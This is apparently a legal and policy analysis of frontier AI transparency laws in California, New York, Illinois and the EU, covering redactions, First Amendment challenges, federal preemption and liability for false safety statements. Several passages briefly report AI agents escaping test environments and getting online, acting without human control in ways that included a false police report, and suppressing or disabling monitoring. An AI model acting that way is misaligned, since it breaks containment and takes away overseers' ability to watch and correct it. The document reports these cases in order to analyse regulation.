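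### Redactions under SB 53

SB 53 lets a developer remove information from the documents it must publish, mainly its safety framework and transparency reports. The California Legislature set three conditions:

1. The redaction must be necessary to protect the developer's trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law.
2. The developer must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, as far as the reason for secrecy allows.
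3. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

In the virus example, the developer could black out the name of the virus and the phrasing on public safety grounds. It would add a note saying that it had removed a biological agent and a method of bypassing safeguards because they could help an attacker. It could not black out the 30% merely because the figure was embarrassing or might lead to a lawsuit.

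"Necessary" is a strict standard, but nobody has to approve a redaction, and the developer doesn't have to send the full text to the state. The Attorney General could seek a penalty by arguing that a heavily redacted document fails to comply with the law, but he would often have only the developer's own note as a basis for suspecting a problem. Trade secrecy is probably the easiest ground to apply too broadly, because almost any unpublished test method has some value to a competitor.

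A developer can also avoid the redaction rules by writing less. A transparency report need only summarise risk assessments, so the developer in the example could write that its model "showed some ability to assist with biological tasks". Because this redacts nothing, the developer would not have to include a note for readers, and the five-year rule would not apply. The rules therefore constrain a company more if it writes a full report and redacts it than if it writes a thin one, although readers of the redacted report at least know that something is missing.

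### New York, Illinois and the Code of Practice

New York and Illinois modelled their acts on California's and also let developers decide what to redact. The audits Illinois requires from 2028 could provide a check that California lacks. An auditor can hardly judge from a redacted copy whether a company follows its framework, so auditors will probably need the unredacted text, which should let them notice excessive redactions.

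Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice give the AI Office their full frameworks and Model Reports. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The public is therefore entitled to less than under SB 53, but European officials can compare the published summary with the full document. Californian officials cannot do this without an investigation.

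### What regulators must keep secret

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request documents that the state holds. SB 53 exempts from the act critical safety incident reports, summaries of risks from developers' internal use of their models, and reports from whistleblowers who work on safety. The state constitution required the Legislature to justify this limit on public access. The Legislature said that publishing such documents might endanger people or interfere with the response to an incident.

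That is a good reason to withhold parts of a report for a time, but the exemption covers the whole report and never expires. If a developer reported an incident in 2027 and fixed the cause within a month, Cal OES could still refuse to release the report in 2037. The rule limiting access to officials with a specific need to know covers only reports related to internal use, so it doesn't apply to incident reports about released models. Officials may also pass incident reports to other parts of government.

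Article 78 of the EU's AI Act binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to professional secrecy. They must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. They may request only the data they strictly need, and must store it securely. Article 55 applies these rules to information submitted by providers of the most capable models. Authorities may still exchange information and issue warnings. Members of the public can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules. The Commission must then weigh commercial harm against any overriding public interest in disclosure, a step that California's exemption does not include.

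### The arguments over confidentiality

A company may describe a failed safeguard more fully to a regulator if competitors and people who might sue it won't read the description. Confidentiality also gives the company time to fix the safeguard before attackers learn of the failure, and it protects the company's investment in research that rivals could otherwise copy.

Confidentiality requires the public to trust the company and a small number of officials, who may lack the expertise to notice a mistake. It also lets a company announce that its model has remarkable abilities, which may attract customers, while withholding the tests that would let others judge the danger. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* argues that the companies building generative AI shouldn't decide what the public learns about it. The institute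 exists to defend free speech, so its support for mandatory disclosure deserves some weight.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The researchers had found them in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

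The public first heard from the government on 2 December, when three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. The three bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) notes that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings unsettled markets that week.

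| What the companies published | What they withheld |
|---|---|
| The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed | Which algorithms are affected |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | How the researchers found them |
| They don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers | Exactly when the researchers found them |
| Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 | |

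The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research. The case for withholding the methods is strong because even these two companies need months to replace their own cryptography, and anyone with the methods could use them against organisations that take longer.

Withholding the names of the algorithms is harder to judge. Publishing them would help a hospital replace the weak algorithms first, but it would also show attackers where to look. The case for withholding the dates is the weakest, because dates would reveal little about how an attack works, and without them outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly". The companies gave no separate reason for keeping the dates secret.

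Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use. The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains how outsiders can check such claims. Anyone can run the HAWK code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES attack is a subtler gain in speed, so a computer-checkable proof would help, but experts must still confirm that it proves the right theorem.

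Outsiders can do neither with the December findings, though The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed, after a US briefing, that the discovery was new and valid.

The transparency laws probably didn't require either company to tell the public anything. The models were unreleased, and a mathematical discovery that injured nobody and involved no deception is not a critical safety incident. At most, the companies had to send Cal OES confidential summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use. If either company later releases its model, it could redact the names of the algorithms from the transparency report to protect public safety or national security.

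### Between secrecy and full publication

One compromise is tiered access, in which a few trusted people see everything and the public sees less. Anthropic, for example, has promised to let independent reviewers see its risk reports almost in full. Such reviewers can catch errors that officials would miss, but the arrangement is less convincing if the company chooses the reviewers. They may also be unable to explain their conclusions in public.

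Delayed publication is common in computer security, where researchers often tell a software maker about a flaw and publish the details once it is fixed. It would suit the cryptographic weaknesses, because the methods will become less dangerous as organisations switch to the new standards. But neither company has promised to publish them later, and SB 53 doesn't require a developer to restore redacted text once the reason for removing it no longer applies. A legislature could require developers to review their redactions every year, and the five-year retention rule ensures that the text would still exist.

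California also relies on anonymised summaries. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must report each year on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without identifying the companies or revealing their trade secrets. Anonymising works better for common events than for rare ones. Because there are only a few frontier developers, describing a single injury could identify the company, and a description vague enough to avoid that would tell readers almost nothing. The annual report covers only incidents, so the public won't learn, even in general terms, what companies have told Cal OES about the risks of internal use.

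### When disclosure becomes compelled speech

A developer may also argue that requiring any disclosure violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people and companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. Courts apply one of three tests to a disclosure law, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
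|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law compels non-commercial speech | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*, 1980) | The law regulates commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* (1985) | The law compels commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial | The law is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

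Food labels are a typical example of the disclosures that *Zauderer* allows, but it is hard to say how closely a safety report resembles a food label.

The main precedent against mandated disclosure in California concerns social media. A state law, AB 587, required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, that these provisions probably violated the First Amendment. He reasoned that the reports were not advertisements, that the platforms had no economic motive to write them, and that each company had to describe its practices in the state's terms and so reveal its opinions on contentious political questions. The court therefore applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that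 the provisions could survive it.

Smith accepted, however, that a platform's existing terms of service may be commercial speech. The court also left open whether California could require platforms to publish those terms and describe how they enforce them, if the state did not ask about particular categories of content.

### xAI's challenge

xAI, now SpaceXAI, is testing those limits in a case about AB 2013, which requires AI developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. It sued in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

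In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" instead of identifying particular trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). On free speech, he thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help customers compare products. He applied intermediate scrutiny and found a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win, which was not enough to block enforcement, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026).

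xAI appealed, and asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the decision. The court had published no ruling by 28 November, Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. xAI wants strict scrutiny, while California's supporters want the *Zauderer* test. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to ingredient labels and distinguishes *X Corp.* because facts about data sets reveal no political opinions.

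### How SB 53 might fare

A broad ruling for xAI could threaten SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts, as Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns. The danger varies by duty.

Confidential reports to Cal OES are probably the safest. Bernal reads *Stolfi*, a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision about drug prices, as treating reports to a government agency more leniently than disclosures made directly to the public. A request to suspend that ruling was before the Supreme Court in July 2026, so the distinction may not last. The basic facts in a transparency report, such as a model's release date and intended uses, also look much like a product label.

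Safety frameworks and summaries of catastrophic risk are more open to a compelled-speech challenge. A developer could argue that experts disagree about whether AI poses such risks, and that SB 53 forces developers to discuss them using the state's definition, much as AB 587 made platforms discuss hate speech. California could answer that the developer summarises only its own tests and safeguards, but the court in *X Corp.* gave little weight to the fact that platforms had to report only policies they already had. A better answer is that SB 53 concerns product safety, and courts have long allowed compulsory safety warnings.

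If a court applied strict scrutiny anyway, California would have a compelling interest in preventing mass deaths. The state would still have to explain why confidential reports to officials would not be enough. It could reply that officials can't check every claim and that customers need the information too, but a court might consider publication broader than necessary.

SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, which would help California defend the act against a trade secret claim. The act is also severable, so the duty to report incidents could survive if a court struck down the duty to publish frameworks. Californians would then depend even more on what Cal OES chose to tell them.

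Under current precedent, SB 53 would probably survive if the Ninth Circuit upholds Bernal's view that product information is commercial speech. A narrow win for xAI, based on trade secrets or on vague terms in AB 2013, would also do little damage to SB 53.

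## Complying with several laws at once

A company that offers one model in the United States and Europe can write most of its safety documents once but must file them with several authorities. California, New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions, so a document that satisfies one state's law usually satisfies the other two. The EU's Code of Practice sets a higher standard, and a document that meets it can also be used in the three states if it covers the ten subjects they require.

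| Duty | Can one text serve several regimes? | What needs a separate filing or extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Yes, all four | The AI Office gets the full version; the states require publication |
| Report on a new model | Yes, for the public part | Machine-readable summaries for Illinois; a full Model Report for the AI Office |
| Summary of risks from internal use | Yes, in the three states | One filing per state; no matching EU report |
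| Incident report | Partly: the facts are the same, but the legal definitions differ | One filing per authority; updates and a final report for the EU |
| Registration | Mostly, in New York and Illinois | Separate statements, renewed every two years in New York and every year in Illinois; none in California; the EU requires a notice about each model instead |
| Independent audit | No | Illinois only |

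A developer can easily handle most of the small differences between the states by drafting for the strictest one. New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California and Illinois ask how it "approaches" them. Gluck thinks the choice of verb may make no practical difference, but a framework written for New York would satisfy the other two states either way. For summaries of internal use, a developer needs the agreement of New York's office to follow any schedule other than every three months, so a quarterly summary works in all three states.

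The Illinois audit can't serve as the outside evaluation in the EU's Code. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company has followed the law and its own framework. The Code calls for outsiders to test the model itself, unless the model resembles one already considered safe enough or the company can't find suitable experts, as CSIS explains.

The widest gap between the EU and the states is in the models they cover. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that three models were above the states' compute threshold in May 2026, and about 15 more were between the EU's threshold and the states'. If so, about five in six models that meet the EU's threshold would need no transparency report in any of the three states, though the true proportion could be quite different.

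Using one framework everywhere also exposes a developer to penalties in several states for the same broken promise. If a developer breaks a promise in its framework in 2028, when all three states will require a framework, each attorney general could seek up to $1 million, for a total of $3 million. A second violation could bring penalties of up to $7 million, because the maximum rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois. Developers that use one framework across the states therefore have another reason to keep their promises vague.

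### Registration and fees in New York

New York and Illinois forbid large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the state's costs. The statement is about the company rather than the safety of its models. The New York State Senate's text requires it to list the company's names and addresses, its owners, and three contacts for officials.

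A private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and anyone who did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company lists only owners of 50% or more, so an investor with a 20% stake could drop out of the next statement if a private company went public. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes hands or the information changes materially.

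The Department of Financial Services will divide the cost of administering the act among the large developers in "pro rata" shares. The act doesn't specify whether those shares depend on revenue, the number of models or something else. If administering the act cost $10 million a year, for example, and five developers shared that equally, each would pay $2 million, or less than 0.4% of its revenue in the previous year.

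After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file a statement or correct false information. That comes to $365,000 for a full year, on top of any unpaid fees. The Attorney General could also argue that a missing statement is a failure to transmit a required document, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million.

The new office is called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT). It opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), and developers have until 1 January 2027 to register. A week after the portal opened, the state's Attorney General, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

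Both states must publish a list of registered developers. The lists will show which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, but not which of their models count as frontier models.

### How New York came to copy California

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 differed considerably from SB 53. It defined large developers by their computing rather than their revenue and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reported that the technology industry lobbied against the bill and that Governor Hochul proposed scaling it back. Lawmakers agreed to her changes, introduced the amendment on 6 January 2026 and finished passing it on 11 March.

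Copying California weakened New York's law in some ways and broadened it in others. The maximum fines fell by 90%, and fewer companies now count as large developers. But CSIS reports that the earlier text defined a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, while the new one lowers the threshold to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries and also covers models that evade human control. Gluck notes that the amendment also removed a requirement that harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

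Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, in *The new frontier*, call this a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect", the spread of California's rules to other states. CSIS puts more weight on the fact that many of the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft the American and European rules, and that state legislators coordinated their bills. The states' figure of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, so the shared definition began as a federal one.

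### A national standard without Congress

Shared definitions can produce a national standard because a developer has little reason to build a different model, or write a different framework, for each state. When a company publishes its framework to comply with California law, people in Texas can read it too. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, compares this to global companies that applied the EU's data protection rules everywhere instead of running separate systems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have already set a national standard in practice.

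This is true of published documents, but confidential reports don't reach other states in the same way. Officials in Texas have no right to see an incident report filed in New York. New York's office may pass reports to "other governmental entities", which could include other states. California may share reports only with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already have.

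State requirements may also diverge again. New York's office can add reporting duties by regulation, such as requiring more information after an incident. A proposed second RAISE Act would require audits by state-licensed auditors and might limit the computing resources companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). CSIS describes a Michigan bill that would cover developers based on their spending on computing and let them decide whether and how to report incidents.

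### When a federal rule can replace a state one

All three acts contain an equivalence clause, which lets a developer comply with a federal rule in place of some or all of the state's own requirements. The text of SB 53 published by Counsel Stack sets out the steps in California:

1. Cal OES adopts a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The federal document's standards for incident reporting must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and it must aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It doesn't have to require any reports to California.
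2. A developer declares to Cal OES that it intends to comply through the federal document.
3. To the extent that the developer meets the federal standard, it counts as complying with California's rules on incident reporting. If it falls short of the federal standard, it violates California law.
4. The arrangement lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration or Cal OES revokes the regulation. Cal OES must revoke it if the federal document no longer meets the conditions.

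The developer must still publish a framework and transparency reports under state law. But the clause could make voluntary federal guidance binding on any developer that chose to rely on it, because guidance documents can be designated and failing to meet a designated one breaks state law.

New York follows the same steps but also requires the developer to send the state a copy of each incident report when it sends the original to federal authorities. California doesn't require copies, so Cal OES could know less about incidents after accepting a federal rule than it does now.

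The Illinois act's clause is broader but harder to use. It allows a federal rule to replace the whole act, but only if the rule addresses catastrophic risk in substantially equivalent ways and requires independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's.

No state appears to have accepted a federal rule, because no suitable one exists. The law firm Davis Polk noted after New York's amendment that there were no federal incident-reporting standards to designate, and the federal government has created none since. The clauses also apply only to federal rules, so a developer that has sent a detailed incident report to the EU's AI Office and another report to New York must still file one in California.

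### The federal position

The Trump administration has mostly tried to restrain state AI laws. In December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. KPMG wrote in August 2026 that it was still unclear whether the three frontier acts would face a challenge under that order.

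A second order, in June 2026, set up a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their most capable models before release. Access can begin up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Federal officials could learn more about a new model this way than California does from a published summary, but the framework doesn't require companies to tell the public anything or to report incidents. As of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

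Congress has neither banned state AI laws nor replaced them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which Dunne describes as a federal version of the three states' approach. The draft would require developers to report on their risk mitigation and safety incidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already evaluates frontier models under voluntary agreements. CAISI would also license independent organisations to audit large developers. The act would override state law.

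### What a federal law would gain and lose

A federal law could give developers a single deadline, form and recipient. CAISI could compare an incident report with its own tests of the model, which would be much harder for a state emergency agency. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would also extend mandatory audits nationwide.

If federal law displaced the state acts, the biggest loss would be independent enforcement. Under the state acts, if California's attorney general decides not to pursue a company, New York's can still act once New York's law is in force. With only a federal law, an administration that disliked the law could leave its duties unenforced, and the secrecy around the voluntary framework suggests that the public might learn little about how officials used the reports. The states would also lose the power to add requirements, as New York did by setting a shorter reporting deadline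 than California's and Illinois did by requiring audits.

Congress could keep most of the benefits by setting a national minimum and letting states enforce it or go further, though companies would still face some differences between states. For incident reporting, the existing equivalence clauses offer a compromise without preemption. A developer could follow one federal reporting rule, and states could still penalise it for violations of that rule.

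### The complaint about a patchwork

AI companies and the administration argue that separate state rules create an expensive patchwork. According to Dunne, state legislatures introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. Those bills cover a wide range of subjects, so a company that sells many kinds of AI product has a lot of law to follow. But the frontier disclosure laws share a template, so they are a poor example of the problem.

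Latham & Watkins expects companies that have prepared for California and New York to need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, with no significant new spending for more than a year. Davis Polk advises developers to reuse their California procedures in New York. Law firms earn money from complicated compliance work, so they have little reason to understate how much is needed. But neither firm estimates the cost in dollars, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that companies must still plan for differences in agencies, audits and whistleblower rules.

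The Illinois audit and the EU's longer reports are likely to be the larger expenses. They add duties, but a company can still obey all four regimes at once. The complaint would be stronger if Michigan passed its bill, because a developer would then have to work out its status under two different tests.

OpenAI has called for common global standards for incident reporting. A common form would be fairly easy to create because the European Commission's template already covers most of what the states ask for. A developer could complete the template once and add the reasons the event qualifies under state law. The states could go further by amending their equivalence clauses to accept reports filed under one another's laws or EU law.

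Agreeing on which incidents to report would be much harder. A global standard based on the states' definition would save companies work, but European officials would stop hearing about thefts of model weights that had not yet injured anyone.

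## Liability for false or misleading safety statements

California's SB 53 prohibits all frontier developers, whatever their revenue, from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they have implemented or complied with their own safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

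On their plain wording, both bans apply wherever a statement appears, whether in a transparency report, a blog post, an interview with the chief executive or a letter to the Attorney General. The first ban also covers exaggeration, so a company could break it by overstating its model's ability to design weapons in order to impress military customers. Both bans cover only risks that are catastrophic as the act defines the term, so a lie about whether a chatbot encourages teenagers to harm themselves would normally fall outside them.

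The legislature did not define "materially". Under other laws on deception, courts generally ask whether the false detail would matter to the people it was meant for, and a California court would probably ask something similar. If a company says 12 experts tested its model when 11 did, the error is unlikely to be material, but saying they had two weeks when they had two days is more likely to be, because most readers would think differently about the test.

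The exemption applies only if the developer acted both in good faith and reasonably. An executive who sincerely repeats a claim that nobody has checked may be acting in good faith but not reasonably. An executive who makes a claim while knowing of an unpublished test that contradicts it is not acting in good faith, even if all the published evidence supports the claim.

In a large company, the person who speaks may not know what other staff know. Suppose that in June 2026, after an OpenAI team had seen test agents on the internet, an OpenAI executive had announced that such agents could not get online. The executive might have believed it. Whether the statement was reasonable would depend on what the executive had asked the staff running the tests. A court that considered everything the company's employees knew would probably reject the defence.

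### One sentence, tested against the facts

Suppose a large developer's framework contains this sentence: "Independent experts test the biological safeguards on every frontier model before we release it." The developer then releases a model.

| What happened | What the developer says afterwards | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| No outsider tested the safeguards | "We followed our framework" | False |
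| Experts tested an early version, and the developer then replaced the safeguards | "Independent experts tested this model's safeguards" | Misleading, because readers will assume that the tests covered the released version |
| The developer hired a reputable firm, which invented its results | "Independent experts tested this model's safeguards" | False but exempt, if the developer made sensible checks and had no reason for doubt |
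| Experts tested the safeguards properly, and a user got around them a week later | "Independent experts tested this model's safeguards" | True, though the safeguards failed |

If a developer's framework, published in January, promises a test that the developer skips in June, the promise was not false when published unless the developer already planned to skip the test. Skipping the test breaches the framework, which is a separate violation. If the developer then claims to have followed the framework, it commits a second violation, and the maximum penalty rises from $1 million to $2 million.

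OpenAI's own statement that it "may" consult outside experts would be hard to prove false even if it never consulted any.

The exemption covers only statements, which matters when a framework's wording is unclear. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. If a court rejected OpenAI's reading of the disputed passage in its Preparedness Framework, the company could still argue that its claim of compliance was honest and reasonable. That argument would not excuse the missing safeguards if the passage was part of the framework that SB 53 requires, because the law has no good-faith exemption for violating a framework.

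### Penalties and who can seek them

| Regime | Maximum penalty | Who brings the case |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation, depending on severity | California's Attorney General |
| RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | New York's Attorney General |
| Illinois Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Illinois's Attorney General |
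| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently gives it incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The Act has no general ban on false safety claims to the public, so a misleading blog post would usually fall under consumer law. However, because Article 101 covers incomplete information, it applies to omissions that might not count as false statements in California.

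Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, so a hospital that bought a model because of a false safety summary would have to rely on contract, fraud or consumer law to recover its money. Safety employees can sue under the act's separate whistleblower provisions if their employer punishes them for reporting a false statement.

A $1 million penalty is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales. The EU maximum for the same company would be $300 million.

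Deterrence also depends on the chance of a penalty and on what the company gains by lying. Suppose a false claim about outside testing lets a developer release a model a month early and earn an extra $20 million, and the chance of a penalty is one in four. The expected cost of a single $1 million penalty is $250,000. At those odds, only a penalty above $80 million would make the lie unprofitable. California could impose that much only by proving more than 80 violations and winning the maximum penalty for each. The act has no rule for counting violations, so a claim repeated in 50 places might be one violation or 50.

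The fine alone is unlikely to deter a large developer that expects a false statement to be profitable. The investigation may be a stronger deterrent, because prosecutors can demand internal records, and those records could support claims by customers or by investors under securities law.

### Consumer-protection law

Older laws cover many of the same statements. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the state need only show that it is likely to deceive the public, not that the company intended to deceive or that anyone lost money.

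A statement covered by the good-faith exemption in California's SB 53 could still be illegal under the older law, because SB 53 does not relieve companies of their duties under other laws. The older law also applies to developers of any size and to risks well short of catastrophe.

The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations can bring the total to $1 million, and courts sometimes count far more. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. The rate was $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

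Private plaintiffs can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law if they have lost money or property, though they can't collect civil penalties. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents in which AI agents acted without human control, including a false report to the Philadelphia police.

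It is uncertain whether such plaintiffs could rely on SB 53 itself. The "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff base a claim on the violation of another statute. Developers would answer that the legislature reserved enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General. The plaintiffs could reply that the legislature reserved only the civil penalty, and that they are asking for an injunction.

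At the federal level, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices, meaning claims or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove intent here either. In 2025 it accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when independent testing had found it to be 53% accurate on general content. The FTC could check a claim that a model had passed a safety test in the same way, if the claim mattered to customers.

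The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks it. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so federal enforcement depends on an agency whose leaders the president appoints.

States without a frontier AI law can act too. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026 under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, among other claims. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times the California rate (PPC Land, 2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman held personally liable, whereas SB 53's penalties apply only to the developer. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed coordinated but separate suits on 14 October. Those eight cases mainly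 concern harm to ChatGPT's users, especially children, so they are a poor guide to how courts would treat statements about catastrophic risk.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the break-in at Hugging Face. He claims that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, which in California means interfering with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

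The first claim relies partly on what OpenAI told the public. The California Department of Justice alleges that the company assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The department also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. The nuisance claim concerns the danger that the testing itself created, so it doesn't depend on any statement.

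According to Xinhua, the state wants:

- court orders to stop the alleged practices and remove the nuisance;
- $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law;
- restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained;
- any profits from the alleged violations.

The state also alleges that OpenAI, which had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control, acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. The gap does not by itself prove deception, because a company can stay silent about an incident without making a false statement. The state's case would be stronger if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, or had described its containment as reliable when it knew about the others. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents and of answering subpoenas largely with public information and redacted messages.

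*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri. He said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working constructively with the Attorney General's office. This response addresses the demand for court-ordered changes better than it addresses the claim of deception, which concerns what OpenAI said before the attack.

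The complaint's caption and introduction do not mention SB 53. The act could still enter the case, since violating it could support a claim under the "unlawful" part of the Unfair Competition Law. But the state chose to frame the case as one of unfair competition and nuisance, and there are several practical reasons for that choice.

California's emergency services office had already said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a report, which would have made a claim over failure to report awkward. A claim over false statements would have been easier, but the state would have had to show that OpenAI's assurances about its test environment concerned catastrophic risk or the company's framework, and then overcome the good-faith exemption. The Unfair Competition Law does not require the state to do either.

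The difference in remedies is probably just as important. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for a civil penalty, so it doesn't expressly allow a court to order safer testing. The older laws let the state ask a court for such an order and for OpenAI's profits.

The choice suggests that SB 53 is too narrow to be the state's main basis for suing after a serious incident that injured nobody. It does not show that OpenAI complied with the act, and the state can still bring a claim under it. The act may also help prosecutors indirectly, by requiring companies to publish detailed claims that prosecutors can then test under the older laws.

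### Whether liability teaches companies to say less

The more specific safety claims a company publishes, the more chances it has to be wrong, so its lawyers may advise it to cut the claims that no law requires. Honest disclosures also carry a risk. Boone reports that the state's complaint cites OpenAI's own October announcement that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

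Requiring developers to publish safety information partly addresses this objection. A large developer can't avoid liability by publishing nothing, because failing to publish a compliant framework or transparency report carries the same maximum penalty as a false statement. The ban on misleading statements also discourages developers from meeting these duties with half-truths. Because SB 53 exempts honest, reasonable mistakes, a company that tests carefully and reports what it found faces little risk of penalties under that act if later evidence proves it wrong.

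Liability for false or misleading safety statements can discourage voluntary disclosure more than mandatory disclosure, because a company can choose not to publish. OpenAI warned of Astra's possible hacking abilities almost four weeks before SB 53 required a report. A more cautious company could have reduced its legal risk by waiting. Even in mandatory documents, vague wording carries less legal risk than specific claims.

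Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring developers to disclose specific facts: whether outsiders tested the final version of the model, for how long, and whether they found a way around its safeguards. Developers can't easily hedge these answers, and others could check some of them with the testers. But more detailed requirements would give developers more to challenge under the First Amendment.

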